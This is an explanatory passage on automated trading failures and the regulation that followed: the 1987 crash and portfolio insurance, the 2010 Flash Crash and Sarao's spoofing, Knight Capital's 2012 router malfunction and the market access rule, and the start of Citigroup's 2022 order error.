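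The exchange chose the four members of Miller's committee, though they were independent of it. The CFTC regulated futures, and the SEC, whose staff were more critical of portfolio insurance, regulated stocks. It would be unfair to dismiss any of the findings for these reasons, but each regulator's staff thought worse of trading that began in the other's market.

The inquiries also lacked evidence. Chicago's records identified each customer's trades to within a minute, but the stock exchanges recorded only which brokers had traded, so investigators had to reconstruct from other sources who had sold stocks and when. They could establish who sold, how much and in what order. Even complete records could not have shown how far prices would have fallen without the portfolio insurers, because there was no comparable day on which the same news had arrived and the insurers' formulas had been switched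 off.

### What other investors could not see

Economists who later studied the crash paid more attention to what buyers believed. Carlson describes a survey that the economist Robert Shiller sent to market participants soon after the crash. Many said they had reacted that day more to the fall in prices than to any particular news. Investors who sell because prices have fallen are following an informal version of the portfolio insurers' rule. If many did so, portfolio insurance was one part of a larger tendency to sell as prices fell, and banning it would have left the other selling in place. The survey's weakness is that people can misjudge their own motives, and someone who sold in a panic might prefer to say he was watching the market.

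Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland published a model in 1990 that explains why a modest amount of automatic selling could have a large effect. Leland had helped invent portfolio insurance and co-founded the leading firm that sold it, so he had a stake in the question. Most investors in the model know little about what stocks are worth and learn partly by watching the price. When it falls, they cannot tell whether the sellers have bad news or are following a formula unrelated to value. Because bad news is possible, they lower their estimates and buy less, so the price falls further. If they knew the sellers were following a formula, they would see a bargain and buy.

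Hidden selling by formula is therefore much more dangerous than selling the same amount after announcing it. Miller and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 1988. They thought fear of further sales by portfolio insurers might have caused as much selling as the insurers themselves did, though they admitted this was hard to document, and they wanted pending sell orders published faster. One way to disclose sales was "sunshine trading", in which a fund announces a large sale in advance so that buyers can prepare. Under the CFTC's rules, an announcement might have counted as illegal prearranged trading, and apparently no insurer tried it on 19 October.

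The economist Sanford Grossman argued that copying options made the problem worse. If funds had bought real put options, everyone could have seen from the rising price of options how much protection investors wanted. A fund that copied an option did not reveal its intentions until prices fell. Miller and colleagues added that regulators had encouraged the copying by setting tight limits on how many options an investor could hold.

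The theory fits the events of Monday, when professional traders could guess at the backlog but most investors could not. Little direct evidence supports it, because nobody recorded what buyers believed about each sale as it happened.

### What changed afterwards

None of these inquiries led to a ban on portfolio insurance. Its users cut back anyway, because they had learned that they could not count on selling at the prices their formulas assumed. The programs that remained gave managers more room to depart from the formulas.

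From February 1988 the New York Stock Exchange barred its members from using DOT, its electronic order-routing system, for index arbitrage on any day when the Dow had moved more than 50 points, then about 3 percent. The limit was first triggered on 6 April. According to press reports that Miller and colleagues cite, traders who had prepared for it sent their orders to the floor by hand, and one broker called the result only "slightly less efficient". Miller's committee objected that the limit raised costs for everyone by making the stock and futures markets harder to link. The Task Force had taken a similar view of the DOT ban of 20 October 1987, which had deprived the futures market of buyers. The exchange was also planning enough computer capacity to handle one billion shares in a day.

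The Task Force proposed circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after prices move by a set amount. It argued that a halt gives firms time to check that their customers can pay, and buyers time to assess prices and come forward. Institutions would also know in advance that they could not always sell. Jammed printers and unanswered telephones had already caused unplanned halts in 1987, and the Task Force thought planned ones would do less harm.

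The main objection to circuit breakers is that a halt traps people who want to sell, and those who see it coming may rush to sell first. Shortly after 13:00 on Monday, news services reported that the chairman of the SEC had mentioned a possible temporary halt, and some traders sold for fear of being locked in. This is weak evidence against circuit breakers, because traders acting on a rumour could not know when trading would stop or for how long. Tuesday's suspension of futures trading is also weak evidence for them. Stocks rose during it, but Miller and colleagues attributed that afternoon's recovery to the companies' buybacks and the Federal Reserve.

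The Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced a daily limit of about 15 percent on moves in its S&P contract soon after the crash. By spring 1988 it had cut this to about 7 percent and added an opening limit of about 2.5 percent, which paused trading for ten minutes when reached. Miller's committee accepted the opening limit but thought the daily one too narrow. In October 1988 the stock and futures exchanges adopted coordinated halts. Stock trading would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400 points. Under these rules, the first halt on 19 October 1987 would have come at about 14:00, by which time portfolio insurers had sold about $3.7 billion in the two markets.

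These halts limited total selling and applied to every firm. But a fall in prices triggered them, regardless of how much formulas still had to sell, so the exchanges could stop trading without learning how large the backlog was.

On NASDAQ, the dealers' association made SOES compulsory in June 1988 through the binding-quote rule that the SOES bandits later exploited. Dealers could no longer leave the system when prices became dangerous. Dealers trading by telephone had failed small investors, and the association responded by reducing dealers' discretion and automating more of the trading. The larger orders that caused most of the trouble in October 1987 stayed outside the system.

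## The official report and account-level data on the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

After 1987, American exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts triggered by large falls in the Dow. By 2010 the smallest fall that could trigger a halt was 10 percent, and a fall of that size no longer did so after 2:30 p.m. On Thursday 6 May 2010 the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points, to about 9 percent below the previous day's close, which was not enough to trigger a halt. Most of the fall came after 2:30, and the market had recovered much of it by shortly after 3:00.

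The official account of the Flash Crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of two regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. The report traces the start of the crash to a single sale of stock-index futures in a nervous market. Investors were worried about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the main futures market had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to about $2.65 billion.

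The contract was the E-mini, which tracks the S&P 500 index and trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, which came to about $55,000 that afternoon. The E-mini has no specialist, and no market maker has a duty to quote prices for it.

### A $4.1 billion sale

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. The regulators did not name the company. According to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. Waddell had said in May that it was one of possibly 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

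A seller of that size could give the order to a dealer, enter smaller orders by hand, or use an execution algorithm. The CFTC and SEC staffs described this as a choice about how much human judgement to involve. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

On the three preceding days, the market traded about 5,900 contracts a minute on average. At that pace, 9 percent of volume is about 530 contracts a minute, and the sale would have taken two hours and 20 minutes. It took about 20 minutes because volume had risen roughly sevenfold.

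The same company had made a sale of similar size within the previous 12 months. That time it combined manual orders with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. The May sale was about 15 times faster. Because the two sales took place on different days, comparing them cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the market. But the earlier sale shows that the company knew how to sell more slowly and with more supervision. The regulators did not establish why it chose differently in May.

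This high-stakes order was 400 times the size of the pension fund's $10 million purchase, but the program sent it in pieces small enough to pass an ordinary limit on order size. A price limit would have worked better. The futures fell 5.1 percent between 2:32 and 2:45, so an instruction to stop 2 percent below the starting price would have halted the program before the worst of the fall.

### Thirteen minutes of falling prices

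High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and arbitrageurs bought many of the first contracts. The arbitrageurs sold shares at the same time, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. The high-frequency traders together accumulated about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually held.

Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the E-Mini futures contracts they had bought earlier. They were competing for buyers with a mutual fund's automated selling program, and the price fell about 3 percent in four minutes.

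Few long-term investors were buying, so the fast traders increasingly bought from and sold to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holding by only about 200. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. Over roughly the same period, the price fell another 1.7 percent, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning.

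At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer halted trading for five seconds. Its "stop logic" does this when the next trade would set off enough stop orders (instructions to buy or sell once the price reaches a set level) to move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders but could not trade. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. Prices steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 the futures were nearly back to where they had started.

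The pause probably helped, since it gave buyers time to respond to very low prices. But one episode can't show what would have happened without the pause. The same mechanism had stopped E-mini trading several times during the financial crisis of 2008.

### How the 9 percent rule fed on itself

The rule treated heavy trading as a sign of plentiful buyers. If volume rose from 30,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, the program would raise its sales from 2,700 to 5,400, even when the extra volume came from intermediaries reselling the same contracts to one another, with no new investor willing to keep them.

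A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands *m* times, counting the first sale. Once sales and volume have settled down:

program's sales = 0.09 × total volume

total volume = other trading + *m* × program's sales

Combining the two gives:

program's sales = 0.09 × other trading ÷ (1 − 0.09*m*)

If other trading is 6,000 contracts a minute, the program sells about 590 a minute when each contract it sells changes hands once, about 980 when each changes hands five times, and 5,400 when each changes hands ten times. Above 11 times, sales have no stable level and keep growing until something else stops them.

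The actual program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute. For the formula to produce that rate, each contract would have to change hands about nine times. This figure overstates the feedback, because other investors were also selling more than usual, which also raised volume.

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post published the day after the report, presented this loop as central to the crash. But the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts between the reopening and about 2:51, while prices were rising, at about 7,000 contracts a minute, more than twice the pace during the fall. Prices could therefore recover rapidly despite selling at 9 percent of volume, provided enough people wanted to buy. The rule was dangerous because the program could not detect whether there were enough buyers.

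### What 15,422 accounts did

Andrei Kirilenko, then an economist at the CFTC, and three co-authors had access to records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on each side. In *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), they sorted the accounts by trading behaviour, because traders in this market have no official labels.

Intermediaries were accounts that bought and sold all day but held little. An intermediary had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the first three days. On average, its position at the end of the day could not exceed 5 percent of what it had traded, and its holdings during the day had to stay within a much narrower range. The 16 busiest intermediaries were labelled high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. Both groups kept their labels on 6 May regardless of how they traded. "Fundamental" buyers and sellers ended a day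 with a net position of at least 15 percent of their trading. "Opportunistic" traders, a mixed group that includes arbitrageurs, fell in between.

| Type of account | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
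| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders (fewer than 10 contracts) | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The most useful finding is how few contracts the intermediaries would hold. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, the market makers never more than 1,500, and the two groups combined never more than 6,000. During the fall, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. Even at their maximum holdings, the intermediaries could have absorbed less than a fifth of this excess. Opportunistic traders bought most of it, and many of them were probably selling shares to offset their purchases.

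The market could absorb large orders easily only if the intermediaries quickly found someone else to take the contracts. It looked able to absorb them regardless, because the sixteen busiest accounts did about a third of all trading on a normal day.

The researchers also measured how each group's holdings changed with the price, second by second. On normal days, when the price rose by one step (a quarter of an index point), the high-frequency traders together bought about 31 contracts in that second, while the market makers sold about 15. Market makers traded against price changes, as a specialist was supposed to do, while high-frequency traders traded in the same direction as the price.

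As prices fell, the high-frequency traders' pattern hardly changed, but the market makers' tendency to buy in the same second as a price drop almost disappeared, although they kept the contracts they had already bought until after the pause. The estimates explain only 2 to 4 percent of the second-by-second changes in holdings, so they describe a general tendency and would be a poor guide to what any one firm did.

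High-frequency traders also often took the last contracts available at a price just before it changed, much as the snipers in the London records did. On the three earlier days they made 34 percent of the sales that took an existing bid, but 55 percent of the last 100 such sales before the price dropped. On 6 May the figures were 26 and 39 percent. This moves the price a moment sooner in a calm market, but in a falling market it uses up the remaining bids faster than slower traders can replace them.

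Kirilenko and colleagues became more cautious over time about whether high-frequency traders made the crash worse. In *The Flash Crash* (2011), Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling worsened volatility. In the 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues also held that these traders had contributed, by competing for the few remaining buyers. In the version that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2016, they report that the high-frequency traders' pattern did not change significantly as prices fell, and they draw no conclusion about cause, because holdings and prices affect each other.

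There is strong evidence that high-frequency traders did not start the fall, because they were buying at first and held small positions. The argument that they amplified it is based mainly on the 2,000 contracts they sold at a bad moment and their habit of taking the last bids. It is plausible, but nobody can say how many points of the fall this selling accounts for.

The study isn't independent of the official report. Regulators used an early draft of the study to write their account, and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The agency later closed academic access to the data, so the results are hard for outsiders to check.

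### Was the sale to blame?

CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, rejected the emphasis on the fund in a statement on 1 October 2010. It said that the orders were legitimate, arrived in small quantities and made up only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume, and that the program did more than half its selling while the market was rising. It also argued that market sentiment was clear well before 2:32. The company had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but the facts it cited about the orders are not in dispute.

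CME's percentages understate the program's share of the selling pressure because total volume includes every contract that intermediaries passed back and forth. The same problem arose in the arguments over portfolio insurance. A better comparison is with other investors who were trying to reduce their holdings. In the 13 minutes of falling prices, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and the program accounted for about 35,000 of them, or over 40 percent. The program was the largest single source of selling pressure, though other fundamental sellers together sold more.

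CME had a better argument about the state of the market before the sale. Kirilenko and colleagues cite work by David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara, who found that trading had become unusually one-sided in the hours before the crash. Market makers are likely to lose money when trading is one-sided, so they have reason to quote less. On this view, intermediaries were already leaving the market when the program began selling.

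The market's division into separate venues may also have mattered. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen examine the large seller's own trades and argue that the link between the E-mini and SPY, the exchange-traded fund that follows the same index, may have broken down during the crash and the recovery.

An arbitrageur who doubts that he can sell SPY at the quoted price stops buying futures. The futures price must then fall until other traders in Chicago will buy every contract the program sells, even if nobody has changed their view of what the index is worth.

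This resembles 19 October 1987, when delays in order routing cut the futures market off from the stock market. It also means the damage from the sale depended on how well other firms' computers were connected, which the fund could hardly have judged.

Menkveld and Yueshen also found that half of the fund's sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which trade at once. This contradicts a claim by Nanex, a data company, that the fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers. The limit orders did make the program less aggressive than a seller dumping contracts at any price.

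### Navinder Sarao's orders

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, at the request of American prosecutors. The prosecutors accused him of "spoofing", placing orders he meant to cancel before anyone could trade with them.

The exchange publishes the number of contracts on offer at each of the ten price steps nearest the last trade, but not who placed the orders. Sarao's program placed large sell orders a few steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved, so they stayed visible and almost never traded. Other traders saw a large supply and lowered their prices. Sarao could then buy at the lower price, cancel the orders and sell after the price recovered.

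According to the authorities, on 6 May his orders were worth up to about $200 million and made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the E-mini market. The CFTC argued that he was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between sell and buy orders, and that this imbalance was one of the conditions that led to the crash. The joint report had not mentioned him. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have identified him from these orders, because their records contained only completed trades.

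The claim that Sarao caused the crash is weak. His program stopped at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used the method on many other days without a crash. The withdrawal of buyers at 2:45 did more damage than an excess of visible sellers. Simulations have produced a similar crash from a large sell order in poor market conditions without any spoofing, though that shows only that his orders were not necessary. The strongest argument against him is that hours of fake sell orders helped to lower prices and discourage buyers before the fund began to sell, but nobody has measured how large this effect was.

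Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to no further time in prison. The plea did not settle the argument about what caused the crash, because spoofing is illegal whether or not it moves the market.

### How the fall reached single shares

The worst prices in individual shares came after the futures had begun to recover. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), about 86 percent of securities never fell as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 price that afternoon. The rest fell further, some to a cent, including the consulting company Accenture, whose shares had traded at about $40. A few trades in the auction house Sotheby's took place at almost $100,000 a share.

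Most firms that quoted share prices had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and many of these programs stopped at about 2:45. Their staff then had to decide whether to continue. They told the regulators that they worried about faulty price data, their limits on losses and holdings, whether their systems could handle the volume, and whether exchanges might cancel trades later. Some firms stayed in the market but offered worse prices, and others withdrew.

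Each pause was sensible. Suppose a program is quoting for a $20 stock, and the price on its data feed drops to $17 within a minute for no known reason. The program may sell shares for $3 less than they are worth if the feed is wrong, or buy from better-informed traders if it is right. Pausing costs the firm a few minutes' income, far less than it could lose by continuing.

Now suppose that ten firms each bid for 1,000 shares near $20, and all have a similar threshold for pausing. If one stops, investors can still sell 9,000 shares near that price. But a fall large enough to stop one program will probably stop the others at about the same time, leaving no bids near $20. Each firm relied on the other nine to keep buying when it paused, the same mistake portfolio insurers had made in 1987. A firm would not have discovered this problem by testing its pause on its own.

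Some market makers posted "stub quotes", such as a bid of one cent, only to satisfy a formal duty to quote on both sides, and did not expect anyone to trade at these prices. But once the real bids above them had gone, market orders traded against the stub quotes. Many of these orders came from small investors whose stop-loss instructions had turned into market orders as prices fell. An investor who had asked to sell if the price fell to $18 might have expected to get about $18 and received one cent instead.

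Wholesalers normally fill small investors' orders themselves, but they made things worse by sending many of those orders to the exchanges just as bids there disappeared. Between 2:45 and 2:50, about 70 percent of the trades against stub quotes that were later cancelled were short sales, so not all the sellers were investors panicking about shares they owned.

Exchanges' precautions raised the same difficulty. The New York Stock Exchange's liquidity replenishment points slowed automatic trading there, but orders could go to other exchanges, where there might be fewer bids. The CFTC and SEC staffs wrote in their May report that they had heard both that these slowdowns took buyers out of the market and that they attracted buyers, and they had not yet decided which was right. Just before 2:40, two exchanges also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the main exchange for exchange-traded funds,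 under a rule that allowed this when another market repeatedly took more than a second to respond.

### Cancelling the trades

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. The cancellations covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Exchange-traded funds made up about 70 percent of the securities affected.

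Cancellation makes trading look more reversible than it is. Suppose a stock stood at $20 at 2:40. The exchanges would have cancelled a sale at $7.90 and returned the shares to the investor. A sale of 100 shares at $8.10 would have stood, leaving the investor $1,190 worse off if the price went back to $20. The exchanges had to set a cutoff, but nobody trading that afternoon knew what it would be.

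It could also cause losses for the buyers whom the market needed. A trader might have bought 1,000 shares at $7 and resold them at $15 a few minutes later, for a profit of $8,000. The exchanges would cancel the purchase but not the sale, because $15 was only 25 percent below $20. The trader would then owe 1,000 shares, and buying them at $20 would turn the profit into a loss of $5,000. Firms that paused because they feared cancellations were responding to a real risk, and the possibility that trades would be undone later made it harder to find buyers at the time.

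The fund's futures sale stood. Reversing it would have meant finding buyers and sellers for thousands of later trades that depended on it.

### Price bands for single stocks

Critics complained that the final report contained no recommendations. Joe Saluzzi, a trader quoted by CNN Money, called it a good synopsis and nothing more. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, listed ideas in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), including circuit breakers and limits on how far prices could rise or fall. By then the exchanges had already begun pausing trading in individual shares. The SEC's chairman told Congress in May that the agency was working with them on this measure, and from June trading in any large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Later that year the SEC approved rules that effectively banned stub quotes.

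The June pause began only after a trade at an extreme price had taken place, so a single mistaken trade could start it. From April 2013 the exchanges replaced it with price bands, under a plan known as Limit Up-Limit Down. For most large companies the bands work as follows:

1. The system calculates a reference price, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes.
2. It sets a band 5 percent either side of that price. If the reference price is $20, nobody may trade below $19 or above $21. The band was twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day and near the close.
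3. If the best bid or offer becomes stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange stops trading in it for at least five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

Under these rules, a $20 share could not have traded at a cent on 6 May, and a halt on one exchange would have halted trading on all of them. The bands apply to everyone, so a firm does not lose business to rivals by observing them. They limit how fast the price may move while a program sells, but not how much it may sell.

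The first severe test came on Monday 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares. American share prices fell sharply at the opening, and many New York stocks had still not started trading several minutes later. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities that day, most of them exchange-traded funds. One large fund that follows the S&P 500 briefly traded about 26 percent below Friday's close, although the index never fell much more than 5 percent.

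A band limits how far a price can move from a recent price, so it cannot help if the recent price is already wrong. Suppose a fund whose shares are worth $190 reopens at $150 because few buyers are present. In the first 15 minutes, a 10 percent band lets the price rise only to $165, and the next band only to about $181. The price must pass both limits before anyone can pay $190, and each limit can trigger another five-minute pause. Many of the day's pauses came while prices were recovering.

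The pauses also interfered with arbitrage. Market makers decide what to bid for a fund from the prices of the shares the fund holds. When many of those shares had not opened or had stopped trading, market makers could not confidently value the fund or hedge a purchase by selling the shares. A halt in one security therefore gave traders a reason to withdraw from another, much as doubts about SPY could have discouraged arbitrageurs from buying futures in 2010.

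The bands prevented trades at a cent or at $100,000. But small investors with stop-loss orders still sold funds for far less than the funds' holdings were worth, and this time most of those sales stood because they took place inside the bands. The exchanges later changed how they reopen a security after a pause, so that the first price is less likely to be far from the security's value. In 2016 the New York Stock Exchange stopped accepting stop orders, though brokers could still offer them to their customers.

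## The enforcement record on Knight Capital's loss of 1 August 2012

The trading pauses that exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash respond to a share's price, regardless of who is trading it, so they give little protection when one firm's program malfunctions in many shares at once. This happened to Knight Capital, a broker in Jersey City, on 1 August 2012. The firm lost over $460 million in 45 minutes.

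Knight traded for itself and for customers, including other brokers that passed on small investors' orders, and did about ten percent of all trading in US-listed shares. The main public source on the failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order settling charges against the firm, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

### Old code on one server

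Knight's order router, SMARS, received parent orders from the firm's other systems and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues until it had filled each parent. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on the servers, where an order could still activate it.

While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the program from sending more child orders once the parent order was full. For a 300-share order, the program would stop after three child orders of 100 shares had traded. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps so that another application could use it. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was full. This caused no problems for seven years because no orders used Power Peg.

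The New York Stock Exchange was due to open its Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for small investors' orders, on 1 August 2012. The SEC had approved it on 3 July. Knight wrote new router code for the scheme and meant to delete Power Peg. To mark orders for the new code, it reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg, so a server that still had the old code started Power Peg when it received a flagged order.

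Starting on 27 July, technicians installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed a server. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but the group responsible for the router did not, and no second technician checked the work.

The first signs of trouble came at 8:01 on 1 August, as Knight's router processed customer orders for trading before the market opened. An internal system e-mailed a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled", and sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The wording may not have helped, since anyone who remembered that Knight had retired Power Peg could have found it reassuring.

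When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders in rapid succession without stopping. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the parent orders were filled, but did not pass this information to the router.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is a normal response to a bad installation, but here that version contained the fault, so new orders arriving with the flag started Power Peg on those seven servers too.

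### 212 orders and 4 million trades

While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, Knight's router, running the faulty code, made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had sold without owning.

The average trade was about 99 shares and added about $1,660 to these positions. In the terms of the exposure formula:

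$1,660 per trade × 1,480 trades a second × 2,700 seconds ≈ $6.6 billion

That is about $148 million a minute. No sensible limit on order size would have helped, because the average trade was no bigger than the orders DOT accepted when it opened in 1976. Knight's router was about one and a half times as fast as the faulty algorithm in the SEC's 2010 example, and it ran for 45 minutes, compared with two in the example.

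Knight's effect on prices, which the formula ignores, probably explains much of the loss. In 75 of the stocks, Knight did more than 20 percent of the trading and contributed to a price move of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those, the price moved more than 10 percent and Knight did more than half of the trading. A firm that pushes a $10 stock up to $11 by buying it pays about $10.50 a share on average, and loses about 50 cents a share if the price falls back to $10 when the buying stops. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its positions. The stock it had bought and the stock it had sold were nearly equal in value, so an ordinary rise or fall in the market would have cost it little.

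The SEC did not record in its order whether exchanges cancelled any of Knight's trades, as they had cancelled many after the Flash Crash. Most of the trades must have stood, because Knight lost its money on the positions it was left with, and a cancelled trade leaves no position.

The loss also caused what the SEC called significant net capital problems, meaning that Knight ran short of the capital that regulators require a broker to hold. The order does not cover how the firm made up the shortfall. On 1 July 2013 Knight's parent company combined with GETCO, another large trading firm, to form KCG Holdings.

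### Controls that could have stopped the router

Knight had controls against mistaken orders in several systems that handled orders before they reached the router, but it checked very little of what the router sent out. This would have been reasonable if the router could only divide orders, not add to them.

| Control the router lacked | What Knight had | Term of the formula it would have cut |
|---|---|---|
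| Comparison of orders sent with orders received | Checks in earlier systems only | Orders per second |
| Capital threshold that blocks new orders | Position limits that blocked nothing | Seconds until a stop |
| Automatic alerts about the firm's exposure | A screen that staff had to watch | Seconds until a stop |
| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | None | Seconds until a stop |
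| Price cap on orders received before the opening | A cap that did not cover them | Value per order |

Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would have been the most direct remedy. For a 300-share parent order, the check would have blocked the fourth 100-share child order, and the mistaken orders would have stopped almost at once.

A capital threshold works differently, because it can stop orders without anyone identifying the error. When Knight's systems could not match a trade to an unfilled order, they put it in an internal account called the 33 Account, which had a position limit of $2 million. At the average rate that morning, the router added that much in under a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If Knight had set a firm-wide threshold of $200 million and connected it to the router, the router would have reached it in about 81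 seconds, and a 7 percent loss on that position would have been $14 million.

Knight relied on people watching a monitoring program called PMON. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account at the opening. PMON did not show the limits, so the person watching had to know them, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The loss grew by about $10 million a minute, on average, while they investigated.

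Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system. The router handled about one percent of all trading in US-listed shares, so switching it off by mistake would have interrupted a large business. But doing so would have lost Knight only some customers' orders and a few minutes' income, far less than it lost by waiting for a diagnosis.

Knight's price cap kept child orders within 9.5 percent of the best quotes at the time the router received the parent order. It did not apply to customers' pre-opening orders for the opening auction, such as the 212. If it had, it would have limited the price Knight paid in the stocks that moved furthest, but the router could have kept trading the rest.

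Knight already had automatic stops that shut down certain strategies in one of its trading groups when profits and losses passed set limits. The SEC did not explain why the router had no similar stop. One possible reason is that a trading strategy obviously puts the firm's money at risk, while a router appears only to carry other people's small orders. A firm that judged risk by the size of each order would also have seen less need for a stop on the router.

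The SEC also listed precautions that would have made the failure less likely, such as a second technician, a retest in 2005, and a system for reading the e-mails. Each guards against one particular way the router could fail. The controls in the table, apart from the price cap, would have limited the damage from many kinds of fault, including ones nobody at Knight had thought of.

The SEC did not suggest that Knight had left out checks to save time, as Automated Trading Desk had before its $3 million error. Knight's router was a high-speed system, so the delay from extra checks may have mattered, but neglect explains the failure at least as well as pressure to be fast does.

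### The market access rule

Knight was already legally required to have such controls. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. Brokers had to comply from July 2011, or from the end of November 2011 for some requirements.

The rule applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange or similar venue, whether the orders come from its customers or from its own trading. The broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to do the following:

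- block orders that would take a customer or the firm itself past a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- block mistaken orders, including those with an unreasonable price or size and those that look like duplicates
- ensure that the firm meets its other regulatory duties

The broker must also describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

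Knight reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. According to the SEC, the review largely consisted of listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked, and it did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight's written description of its controls at first left out one of its largest trading groups, and months later it was still missing important systems. Staff disagreed about whether some of the follow-up reviews required them to judge the controls or only to note that they existed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that it complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error.

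Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend test, one of its market-making desks kept using the test data when trading began on Monday, and its programs quoted prices based on that data. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. In response, it restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. These were sensible repairs to that system, and the router lacked a control like the automatic stop. But Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, and ten months later it lost about 60 times as much.

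The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of what the error had cost Knight, and required the firm to hire an independent consultant. It was the agency's first case under Rule 15c3-5. Exchanges had brought at least two earlier cases, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client note, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. WilmerHale adds that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so brokers had to work out from the Knight order what the agency expected.

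The rule lets firms choose their own thresholds and controls, which makes sense because a threshold that suits a small broker would halt a large one's normal trading. But this flexibility also lets a firm wrongly convince itself that it complies, as Knight did. Because the rule binds every broker, at least a careful firm is not at a competitive disadvantage for having checks.

### Citigroup's basket of 2 May 2022

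Ten years after Knight's loss, a trader in London made a mistake that was much larger in nominal value but did less damage. Two British regulators fined Citigroup's London trading firm for it in 2024. They were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the safety of banks and large trading firms. The facts here come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

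The trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A tool for building such baskets was unavailable that morning, so the trader used the order system directly. It had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

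The trader then checked one figure on the screen, the basket's value at a reference price. The price data had failed to arrive, and the system had used minus one instead. Fifty-eight million units multiplied by minus one gave minus 58 million, which looked right to a trader who was selling $58 million of shares. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

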